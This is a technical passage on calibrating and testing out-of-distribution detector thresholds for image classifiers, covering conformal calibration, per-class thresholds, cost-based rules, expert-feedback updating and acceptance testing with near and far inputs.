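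Setting the threshold on held-out ID images controls the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, because the calculation uses no OOD images. In the same example, a threshold of −1.645 misses 1% of far inputs and 74% of near ones. Real detectors can do worse. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites miss rates of 60% to 96% under the 95% rule on the original OpenOOD benchmark. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives a range of 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Both papers call these false positive rates.

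### Assuming a bell curve

Some monitors set their limits from a mean and a standard deviation instead of sorted scores. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe such a rule for the value of a single neuron. The monitor accepts values within three standard deviations of the mean, which covers 99.7% of a Gaussian distribution. Cheng and colleagues advise against assuming a Gaussian arbitrarily. They recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

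$$P(|S - \mu| \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{k^2}$$

With $k = 3$, up to a ninth of the values can lie at or beyond the limits, so the inequality guarantees only 88.9% coverage. The proportion reaches a ninth when, for example, eight ninths of the scores equal the mean and the rest lie exactly three standard deviations away, half above and half below. To guarantee 99.7% coverage, $k$ would have to be $\sqrt{1/0.003}$, or about 18.3.

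An OOD detector usually rejects only low scores, so the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, Cantelli's inequality, applies. It limits the share of scores at or below $\mu - k\sigma$ to $1/(1+k^2)$. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% then requires $k = 4.36$, compared with 1.645 if the scores are known to be Gaussian. If the scores are in fact Gaussian, a threshold of $\mu - 4.36\sigma$ produces almost no false alarms, but it misses practically all near inputs and 64% of far ones, compared with 1% of far ones at $\mu - 1.645\sigma$.

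Another problem with the three-standard-deviation rule is that it can reject many ID images when a monitor applies it to many neurons at once. With 512 independent Gaussian features, 75% of ID images would have at least one feature outside its limits. Cheng and colleagues describe a variant that tolerates a few violations, but under the same assumptions, tolerating two would still reject 16% of ID images. Real features are correlated, so the true figures would differ, and the only way to find them is to count rejections on held-out images.

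### Conformal calibration

Sorting held-out scores avoids any assumption about their shape. Conformal calibration is a version of this approach with an exact guarantee for a finite number of images. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from $n$ held-out ID images, the calibration set, and compute a p-value for each new image $x$:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

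The p-value of an image $x$ is $p(x) = (k+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration images and $k$ is the number of them that score no higher than $x$. The detector rejects $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most the target false-alarm rate $\alpha$. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, a p-value of 50/1001 is just below the target and 51/1001 is just above it, so the detector rejects any image that scores below the 50th smallest calibration score.

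The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new image is ID, it comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 calibration images, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001 when all the scores are sorted. The detector rejects the image if its score is among the lowest 50, which happens with probability 50/1001, or just under 5%.

That probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, but the engineer has only one. An unlucky set may contain too few low-scoring images, which pushes the threshold up. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to show that the false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n + 1 - \ell$, where $\ell$ is the rank of the threshold, here 50. The rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 5% for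 nearly half of them. An engineer who wants to be at least 90% sure of staying within 5% can instead reject scores below the 41st smallest.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this distribution on real images. They used house numbers from SVHN as the ID data and split about 530,000 of them into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10% and measured the actual rate on all the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10% as the Beta distribution predicts. For sets of this size, the predicted standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points.

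Stricter false-alarm targets need many more calibration images. With $n$ calibration images and a target rate of $\alpha$, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate, as a fraction of the target, is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. Keeping the standard deviation to a tenth of the target takes 2,000 images for a 5% target, 10,000 for 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector calibrated on 1,000 images cannot reject any image at a target below about 0.1%.

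An engineer may also want to compare many thresholds on the calibration set before choosing one. The Beta distribution doesn't cover this, because it applies only when the target was fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues derive upper bounds that hold at every threshold simultaneously. With 1,000 images and 90% confidence, one of these bounds raises a p-value of about 2.5% to 3.8%. An older, simpler bound adds 3.9 percentage points to every p-value, which would give 6.4%.

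Novello and colleagues use bounds of this kind to correct the AUROCs in OpenOOD. At 99% confidence, the AUROC of the top softmax probability on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.877 to 0.866 on the near group and from 0.910 to 0.900 on the far group. The correction is larger than many of the published differences between detectors, but it lowers most detectors' AUROCs by similar amounts and so rarely changes their order. It accounts only for chance in which ID test images were chosen, and a different selection of OOD images could change the AUROC much more.

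Conformal p-values keep the images in the same order as the original score, so the detector's AUROC stays about the same. Calibration therefore doesn't make near out-of-distribution images easier to detect.

### Calibrating on video

The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning the calibration images and the new ID image are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent images from one distribution satisfy this condition, but video frames usually don't, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and get nearly the same score.

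Suppose an engineer calibrates a driving system on 1,000 frames from ten clips, each with 100 frames that all get the same score. The 50th smallest score is the score of the lowest clip. A frame from a new clip falls below it with probability 1/11, or 9%, instead of 5%. The false-alarm rate also varies much more between calibration sets, because the engineer has in effect only ten images. For one set in twenty, it would exceed 26%.

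Calibrating on one frame from each of 1,000 separate drives would restore the guarantee for a frame from another such drive. False alarms would still come in bursts, because a detector that rejects one frame of a rainy junction will probably reject the next hundred. If all the calibration drives took place in summer, the first snow would break exchangeability no matter how carefully the engineer chose the frames.

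### A threshold for each class

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between classes. For example, huskies may score lower than beagles in a dog classifier because they vary more in appearance. A single threshold might then reject 9% of huskies and 1% of beagles. The engineer can instead set a threshold for each class at a quantile of that class's scores, and compare each image's score with the threshold for its predicted class.

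In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on microscope slides of mouse liver, which drug developers examine for signs of toxicity. Their system labels each pixel as healthy tissue, one of several known lesions, or OOD. Using features from a DINOv2 model fine-tuned on the slides, it scores each pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the predicted class. They kept two categories out of training to use as OOD data. Apoptosis, the death of single cells, served as near-OOD data because it resembles some known lesions, while folds, blurring and staining faults served as far-OOD data.

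Known lesions scored much lower than healthy tissue, so a single threshold that suited healthy tissue rejected many of them. A small overall rejection rate does little to prevent this. If lesions make up 5% of the pixels, a threshold that rejects 1% of all pixels could reject a fifth of the lesions and no healthy tissue. The table compares the two approaches on the test slides:

| Error | Single threshold | Per-class thresholds |
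|---|---|---|
| Known lesion flagged as OOD | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| OOD tissue labelled as a known lesion | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| OOD tissue labelled as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Healthy tissue labelled as a lesion or OOD | 0.32% | 0.35% |

With lower thresholds for the lesion classes, the system correctly names far more lesions but also accepts more OOD tissue that resembles them. Graf and colleagues prefer the per-class thresholds because known lesions are likely to occur more often than OOD tissue. Calling 10.5% of OOD tissue a known lesion could be a serious fault in a system that acts on the label without human review. The table pools the near and far categories, so it doesn't show how much of that 10.5% is apoptosis.

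Graf and colleagues chose the single threshold and the per-class thresholds separately. Each time, they took the setting with the fewest false alarms on validation slides among those that called at most 0.25% of lesions healthy. The single threshold accepted 98.6% of pixels and the per-class thresholds 99.6%. Some of the drop from 28.1% to 3.6% may therefore come from accepting more pixels overall rather than from using per-class thresholds.

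Graf and colleagues took the quantiles from training and validation slides combined, although the usual practice is to leave training data out. The per-class thresholds were meant to reject 0.4% of pixels in each predicted class, but they flagged 3.6% of known lesions in the test slides as OOD. Reusing training slides would raise the rate. So would differences between laboratory studies, because the test slides came from different studies than the other slides, and a new study's slides aren't fully exchangeable with earlier ones. Graf and colleagues give a related example, in which false-alarm rates differed between validation and test slides because healthy livers contained different amounts of glycogen, a stored sugar.

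Per-class thresholds also divide the calibration set into smaller groups. If 1,000 images are split evenly among 100 classes, each class has ten, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%. A conformal detector with a 5% false-alarm target would therefore never reject anything. It needs at least 19 calibration images per class to reject any image, and many more to keep the false-alarm rate close to the target.

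### Rare inputs and unequal costs

A detector whose false-alarm rate is 5%, as intended, can still be impractical if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector catches 40% of these while rejecting 5% of ID inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 99,900 are ID, so the detector raises 40 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. Only 0.8% of its alarms are real. Catching every OOD input would raise that share to only 2%.

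The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04% for half of the alarms to be real while the detector catches 40% of OOD inputs. Setting a threshold that achieves this rate to within a tenth of its value takes 250,000 calibration images, by the rule of thumb above. The share of real alarms also depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. If one in ten inputs were OOD instead of one in 1,000, 47% of the original detector's alarms would be real. A test set with a large share of OOD images can therefore make alarms look far more reliable than they will be in use.

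Bates and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, for a batch of $m$ inputs. Their method sorts the p-values, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $r\alpha/m$, and rejects the $r$ inputs with the smallest p-values. On average over calibration sets, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the rejected inputs are ID. With a batch of 10,000 and $\alpha = 10\%$, rejecting ten inputs requires p-values of at most 0.0001, which are possible only with at least 9,999 calibration images. With 1,000 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, so the method rejects either at least 100 inputs or none.

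Setting a limit on false alarms of either kind ignores what each error costs. If the engineer can estimate the costs, a direct approach is to minimise their expected total. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ the cost of a miss. The expected cost per input at threshold $\lambda$ is

$$C(\lambda) = (1 - \pi)\, c_F\, P_{\text{in}}(S < \lambda) + \pi\, c_M\, P_{\text{out}}(S \ge \lambda)$$

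Raising the threshold slightly adds false alarms in proportion to the density of ID scores at that point, $f_{\text{in}}$, and removes misses in proportion to the density of OOD scores, $f_{\text{out}}$. The detector should therefore reject a score $s$ when

$$\frac{f_{\text{out}}(s)}{f_{\text{in}}(s)} > \frac{(1 - \pi)\, c_F}{\pi\, c_M}$$

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The table applies the rule to the bell-curve example, with near inputs at $d = 1$ and far ones at $d = 4$. The last column gives the total harm per 1,000 inputs, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100.

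| OOD inputs | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | None, accept everything | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Near | −1.645 (usual rule) | 5% | 74% | 124 |
| Near | −2.80 (lowest cost) | 0.3% | 96% | 99 |
| Far | −1.645 (usual rule) | 5% | 1% | 51 |
| Far | −2.58 (lowest cost) | 0.5% | 8% | 13 |

For near inputs, the usual rule does worse than having no detector, and the best threshold is so low that it rejects almost nothing. If a miss is instead counted as 1,000 times as serious as a false alarm, the best threshold is −0.5, which misses 31% of near inputs and rejects 31% of ID inputs.

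The rule requires the distribution of OOD scores, which the engineer rarely knows before the system is in use. The engineer can estimate it from OOD images collected beforehand or learn it from the inputs the system receives.

### Updating the threshold in use

Vishwakarma and colleagues take the second route for systems in which an expert examines every rejected input. They reverse the usual rule by having the engineer fix the largest acceptable miss rate, say 5%. The system then searches for the lowest threshold that meets it, so that as few inputs as possible go to the expert.

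The threshold starts so high that the expert sees every input. Each time the expert confirms that an input is OOD, the system adds that input's score to a list and uses the list to estimate the miss rate at every candidate threshold. Once the threshold has come down, the system accepts some inputs automatically but still sends a small random share of these to the expert as spot checks. If the share is 10%, each OOD input found this way counts as ten in the estimate, because the expert checks only one in ten of the accepted inputs.

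The system adds a safety margin $\psi$ to the estimated miss rate and uses the lowest threshold at which the sum is at most 5%. The margin depends on the number $N$ of confirmed OOD inputs:

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2 \ln \ln \frac{3cN}{2} + \ln \frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}$$

Here $L$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. The factor $c$ starts at 1 and grows as more of the evidence comes from spot checks. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, after an initial number of OOD inputs, the true miss rate stays within its limit at all times with high probability. The proof assumes that inputs are independent, the ID and OOD distributions don't change, and extreme scores are rare. The procedure also treats the expert's labels as correct.

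The guarantee requires a great deal of labelling. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, the expert must confirm more than 18,000 OOD inputs before the margin falls to 5%. If a fifth of all inputs are OOD, as in one of the paper's synthetic tests, the expert has to examine about 90,000 inputs before the system can accept any on its own. If only one in 1,000 is OOD, the expert has to examine about 18 million. A tighter margin would help, but even a single check of a fixed threshold needs 59 OOD inputs without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Finding those 59 takes about 59,000 inputs when one in 1,000 is OOD.

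The system saves less work when the OOD inputs are near. In the bell-curve example, a threshold that limits misses to 5% sends 0.9% of ID inputs to the expert if the OOD inputs are far, but 74% if they are near.

Yamada and colleagues try to reduce that burden by updating the score as well. Once the expert has confirmed enough new OOD inputs, their system trains a new scoring function to separate these from stored ID data. It adopts the new function only if that function accepts clearly more ID inputs, then recalculates the threshold with a safety margin. Their proof covers a variant that sets the threshold using only inputs received after the new function was trained. Inputs used to train the function would look too easy to separate, which is also why training images are unsuitable for ordinary calibration.

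Neither method can guarantee its miss rate when the kind of OOD input changes. Suppose a system has seen only far inputs and settled on a threshold of −2.355, which misses 5% of them. If near inputs then replace the far ones, the system misses 91% of the near inputs until it has enough new evidence to raise the threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues shorten this period by estimating the miss rate from a window of recent inputs. A shorter window lets the system react sooner but contains fewer OOD inputs, which widens the safety margin and sends more ordinary images to the expert.

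## Testing a threshold on near and far inputs

The usual rule for setting a threshold fixes a detector's false-alarm rate but leaves its miss rate unknown. Before relying on the threshold, an engineer has to measure the miss rate and compare it with a pass mark. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes requirements that could provide this pass mark, based on the system's intended operating domain.

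The detector should accept only inputs inside that domain. If a driving system isn't meant for snow, its detector must reject snowy scenes. The network's error rate on the accepted inputs must also stay below a stated bound.

An engineer has to check both, because rare OOD inputs barely affect accuracy or the overall error rate. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and the classifier is wrong on 2% of accepted ID inputs, the error rate on accepted inputs is 2.0% with a detector that catches every OOD input and 2.1% with one that catches none, so both detectors would meet a bound of 3%.

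A detector that rejects every image satisfies both requirements, so the engineer also has to set a limit on false alarms.

Testing a threshold on sampled images can show, with a stated level of confidence, that the miss rate on a particular kind of input is below some limit. It can't prove that every accepted input lies inside the domain. Even if the detector rejects a thousand snow scenes, it might accept another, and one is enough to disprove the claim. Calling a threshold "validated" therefore means little without stating the kinds of input, the limits and the confidence level.

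The domain's boundary must also be visible in the images. Cheng and colleagues point out that a detector is unlikely to tell Munich from other German cities, so they advise describing the domain by features such as the weather. A system approved only for Munich would need another way to enforce that restriction.

### A test procedure

An acceptance test for a threshold could run as follows:

1. Write down the intended domain, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and the highest acceptable miss rates for near and far inputs.
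2. Choose the threshold on tuning images, then freeze it.
3. Collect new ID images, several families of near-OOD images and several families of far-OOD images. A family is a group of images of one kind or from one source, such as wild dogs or house numbers. Leave out any family that played a part in training or tuning.
4. Run the detector on everything with the same threshold, and count the false alarms on the ID set and the misses in each family separately.
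5. Calculate a confidence interval for each rate, and pass the threshold only if the upper end of every interval is below its limit.

If the engineer changes the threshold after a failure, the test images have become tuning images, and the next test needs new ones.

Parts of this procedure are published recommendations. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) recommends using one threshold for all OOD datasets and tuning it on ID images or on an OOD set not used in the final test. Benchmarks often set a different threshold for each OOD dataset, which is impossible in a working system because the source of the next input is unknown. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for each OOD class, and Cheng and colleagues call for hypothesis tests and for data from outside the domain.

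Combining these into one acceptance test, with separate limits for near and far inputs, is an inference from their work, not an established protocol. In a tutorial on runtime monitoring from the same year, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan observed that the field lacked a rigorous way to validate OOD detectors.

Their tutorial also illustrates why the test needs families that weren't used in tuning. They ran a handwritten-digit classifier on 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it gave about 4,000 of them a top probability above 0.95. Dividing the logits by 3 before softmax and rejecting any image with a top probability below 0.6 removed many of them. But clothing was the only OOD data, so the experiment can't show whether 0.6 would also work for handwritten letters. They describe their own experiment as an example of unprincipled data collection.

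Tuning on half of the clothing pictures and testing on the other half wouldn't solve the problem. Dang and colleagues note that many studies split their test data this way, which amounts to knowing in advance what the system will face. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that detectors quickly approached chance as the images became more realistic.

Natural images from outside the domain are hard to collect if the system runs only inside it. Cheng and colleagues suggest first installing the cameras in cars for driver assistance, which owners will use in all conditions. A year of recordings from such a fleet would include snow even if the later self-driving system is not meant to handle it.

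### How many images the test needs

Suppose a detector accepts 120 of 200 near images and 297 of 1,800 far ones. Its miss rates are 60% and 16.5%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 53% to 67% and 15% to 18%. Pooling the images gives 417 misses in 2,000, or 21%, because 90% of the images are far. The pooled interval, 19% to 23%, is narrow but contains neither group's miss rate. The detector would pass a 25% limit on the pooled miss rate despite accepting most near images. If 90% of the OOD images it received in use were near, its overall miss rate would be 56%.

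A perfect result also leaves some uncertainty. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent images is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero misses in 300 images shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a miss. If the detector misses one image, the engineer needs 473 images instead of 299 to show a miss rate below 1%.

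As in calibration, the images have to be independent. If the 300 images are frames from only ten video clips, the upper bound can rise to 26%.

Even a test on 300 independent images measures the detector only on the family they came from. If the detector rejects 300 images of house numbers, that is no evidence that it will reject wolves. If the engineer could draw families at random, passing on 59 of them would show, with 95% confidence, that the detector fails on fewer than 5% of all families. But nobody can sample families this way, as Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge.

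Adding more families doesn't require stricter confidence intervals if the detector must pass on all of them. If its true miss rate on one family is at least 1%, it has at most about a 5% chance of rejecting all 300 images from that family, and its chance of passing the whole test can't be higher than that. But testing several detectors does raise the chance that one passes by luck. If an engineer tests ten independent detectors that each miss 1% of a family, using 300 new images each time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them shows no misses.

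### Failing only the near or the far test

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN slightly alters the image, divides the logits by a temperature, and takes the top softmax probability. SNGP trains the network so that its features preserve distances between images. The table gives their miss rates on Tiny ImageNet, LSUN scenes, and SVHN house numbers. The thresholds in the first two rows follow the usual 5% rule. Those in the last two are set where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate on CIFAR-100.

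| Detector and threshold | False alarms | Tiny ImageNet (near) | LSUN (far) | SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 5% rule | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| SNGP, 5% rule | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| ODIN, tuned on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, tuned on CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Suppose the miss rate must not exceed 10% on any set. Under the 5% rule, ODIN would pass on the near set but fail on both far sets, accepting half of the house numbers. SNGP would fail on the near set and pass on both far sets. An engineer would therefore choose ODIN after running only the near test and SNGP after running only the far test.

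There is no published rule for interpreting such failures, but the scores suggest some likely causes. Failing only the near test usually means that the new classes' scores overlap with those of the known classes. The AUROC on the near set shows how much a different threshold could help. If it is low, moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, and the system needs better features, a narrower domain or a person to review its decisions. If it is high, a stricter threshold may reduce misses with an acceptable rise in false alarms. SNGP's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet is 0.974, and raising its false-alarm rate from 5% to 16% cuts its misses there from 14% to 3%.

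The engineer should also inspect the missed images, because some may contain known objects, as many in SSB-hard do.

A few classes may account for most of the misses. Among the detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average miss rate on NINCO, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of donuts as familiar. The fur seals can be recognised, since a Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which includes fur seals, identified 92% of these images correctly.

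Failing only the far test suggests that the score measures something other than resemblance to the training data. The network may respond strongly to backgrounds or textures, or the score may not depend on the features that set the far images apart. This failure is alarming because a person would see at once that the image doesn't belong, but it may be easier to repair. The engineer can add a second detector of a different kind and accept an image only if both accept it. If each rejects 2.5% of ID images, the pair rejects at most 5%.

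### Synthetic unit tests

A far test can also use artificial images. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images of one simple kind, such as plain black, white or grey. They suggest that a detector should fail a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's images at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

They count failures instead of averaging the miss rates with NINCO's. A 20% miss rate on single-colour images would be a serious fault, but as one class among 65 it would add only 0.3 percentage points to the average.

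Many detectors that do well on photographs fail these tests. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance had a good average miss rate on NINCO but accepted every black, white and grey image. The top softmax probability on the same network accepted none of them. A failed camera or a covered lens could produce such images, so the simple tests are still necessary when a detector does well on difficult photographs.

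The 400 images in a unit test are too similar to count as 400 independent pieces of evidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues took the images' sizes and file formats from random ImageNet images, and plain black images can differ in little else. Rejecting all 400 shows that a detector handles black images, but not that it handles every kind of camera failure. Some detectors mostly passed the single-colour test but accepted every black image.

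### Tuning the threshold with OOD images

The procedure does not specify whether the tuning images should include OOD inputs. Dang and colleagues compared the options using 24 monitors, one for each combination of four scores, two network designs and three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN). The scores were the top softmax probability, the energy, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which checks whether an image's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features.

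Each monitor was tested against nine threats. Three were datasets of new classes, three were changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make the classifier get it wrong. The monitor had to reject wrong predictions, whether the image was ID or OOD.

Dang and colleagues took each of the nine threats in turn as the target and built four tuning sets for it. One contained only ID images, and the other three added images from the target threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. For each target, they used the same test set of held-out ID and target images with all four tuning sets.

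They first chose the threshold with the best F1, a common measure that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of wrong predictions caught. In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected the entire test set, because the tuning sets contained very unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions. They then tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples from the smaller group before calculating F1. The other was to use the g-mean, which doesn't depend on the size of the groups:

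$$g = \sqrt{(1 - \text{miss rate})(1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

Here a miss means accepting a wrong prediction, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one. A monitor that rejects everything has a false-alarm rate of 1, so its g-mean is 0.

Across the 216 combinations of monitor and threat, tuning on ID images plus the target threat worked best. Adding the other eight threats to that set made the results worse. When the set included those eight, also including the target made no significant difference, probably because their images far outnumbered the target's.

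When the target threat was unknown, adding the other eight threats to the ID images helped if the threshold maximised the balanced F1 but hurt if it maximised the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach. ID images alone gave significantly higher g-means on the test sets, with no significant difference in F1. They therefore recommend using ID images alone, tuned with the g-mean, when the threat is unknown. This method also achieved a better F1 and g-mean than the 95% rule, but with more false alarms.

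They illustrate the differences with a Mahalanobis monitor for a CIFAR-10 classifier under one of the adversarial attacks. These are the results with g-mean tuning:

| Tuning set | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ID only | 9% | 32% |
| ID and the target attack | 12% | 29% |
| ID and the other eight threats | 39% | 16% |

The monitor's AUROC is 0.848 in every row, and only the threshold changes. The eight other threats included altered images that had unusual scores but that the classifier still labelled correctly. Tuning produced a lenient threshold to avoid rejecting these images, but that threshold let through many of the attack's wrong predictions. Dang and colleagues picked this example because the differences were especially large.

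ID-only tuning succeeded partly because of how Dang and colleagues defined the task. Their classifiers got between 7% and 27% of ID images wrong, so the ID images included examples that the monitor should reject. If the task is to reject OOD inputs, an ID tuning set contains nothing to reject, so the g-mean can't be calculated. The study also doesn't report near and far inputs separately, and the eight other threats were very mixed. Dang and colleagues suggest that threats closely related to the expected one might work better, but did not test this.

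Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' results seem more favourable to tuning with OOD images. Tuning ODIN on CIFAR-100 instead of using the 5% rule cut its misses on house numbers from 51% to 17%, but raised false alarms from 5% to 20%. An engineer could have set a 20% false-alarm rate without any OOD images. The OOD images were useful mainly for showing that the 5% rule missed too much.

That information also depends on which OOD images the engineer uses. Applying the same rule to Tiny ImageNet would have given ODIN a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, and ODIN would still have missed about half of the house numbers. So even a near tuning set can give a threshold that is too lenient for far inputs.

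Dang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that monitors exist mainly to catch unforeseen inputs. If engineers have examples of a threat, they will usually add them to the classifier's training data. But training can't remove every known hazard. If a safety analysis identifies wolves as a likely problem for a dog classifier, it makes sense to tune on wolves, as long as the test also includes families that the analysis did not name.

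### AUTC

If engineers can't be sure of finding the best threshold, they may prefer a detector whose error rates change little when the threshold moves. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to measure this. It applies to scores between 0 and 1 and averages the false-alarm and miss rates over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{false-alarm rate}(\lambda)\, d\lambda + \int_0^1 \text{miss rate}(\lambda)\, d\lambda\right)$$

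Lower is better. The first integral equals 1 minus the mean ID score, and the second equals the mean OOD score, so the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\text{mean ID score} - \text{mean OOD score})}{2}$$

Suppose one detector gives every ID image a score of 0.9 and every OOD image 0.1, while another gives them 0.52 and 0.50, respectively. Both have a perfect AUROC of 1, but their AUTCs are 0.10 and 0.49. The first detector separates the two groups at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, while the second needs one between 0.50 and 0.52.

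AUTC depends on the scale of the scores. Stretching the second detector's scores so that 0.52 becomes 0.9 and 0.50 becomes 0.1 would lower its AUTC to 0.10, but the detector would still confuse the same images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this and note that AUTC gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

A better AUTC doesn't guarantee fewer misses. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN (0.264 against 0.336), but under the 5% rule it misses 14% of the images, while ODIN misses 4%. Each detector's miss rate changed most between the two thresholds on the dataset where its AUTC was worst. Its AUROC was also worst there, so the experiment doesn't show that AUTC adds useful information beyond AUROC.

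Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether greater separation makes detection more robust, and they recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold as well. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95.

### Why passing doesn't cover every OOD input

A detector's miss rate varies with the OOD inputs it receives, while its false-alarm rate depends only on the ID distribution. This follows from treating detection as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the input is ID, as *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) does. *The Signal in the Noise* derives a miss rate for its detector only after assuming a particular OOD distribution.

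If a detector accepts even one OOD image, it fails completely on an OOD distribution that produces only that image. A detector that rejected all 300 test images may still accept many other OOD images.

Overlap between the distributions limits even the best detector. Let $A$ be the set of images that a detector accepts, and let $P_{\text{in}}(A)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(A)$ be the shares of ID and OOD inputs that fall in it. The false-alarm rate is $1 - P_{\text{in}}(A)$ and the miss rate is $P_{\text{out}}(A)$, so

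$$\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} = 1 - \left(P_{\text{in}}(A) - P_{\text{out}}(A)\right) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) calls $1 - \mathrm{TV}$ the overlap index. The bound is a form of Le Cam's inequality, a standard statistical result that *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) uses to study how people choose between options. Applying it to OOD detection is an inference from the definition of total variation.

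In the bell-curve example, the total variation distance between the scores is 0.38 for near inputs ($d = 1$) and 0.95 for far ones ($d = 4$). The two error rates therefore add up to at least 62% for near inputs and 5% for far ones, wherever the engineer puts the threshold. For near inputs, the 5% rule gives a sum of 79%, 17 points above the minimum.

A better score could lower that minimum by keeping differences between images that the current score discards. No score can create differences, so the overlap between the images themselves limits how low the minimum can go. That overlap may be large for violins and violas and small for huskies and wolves, but nobody can calculate it for unforeseen inputs.

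Removing the overlap doesn't solve the problem either. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether an algorithm trained only on ID examples can approach the best possible detector as the number of examples grows, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given collection. They prove that no algorithm can do this when the collection contains all possible pairs, except in the trivial case where the available classifiers don't differ in what they reject. Even when the collection contains only pairs without overlap, no algorithm succeeds if the available classifiers have limited complexity, under fairly mild conditions.

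For example, suppose the training data are 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. They may come from a distribution that covers the whole range, with all OOD inputs outside it, or from a billion tiny intervals within the range, with OOD inputs in the gaps. The training data look the same either way, but a detector should accept a number from a gap only in the first case. Collecting a million numbers wouldn't show which one is true, because there could be even more intervals.

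*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so measuring AUROC instead of error rates at a threshold doesn't avoid the difficulty.

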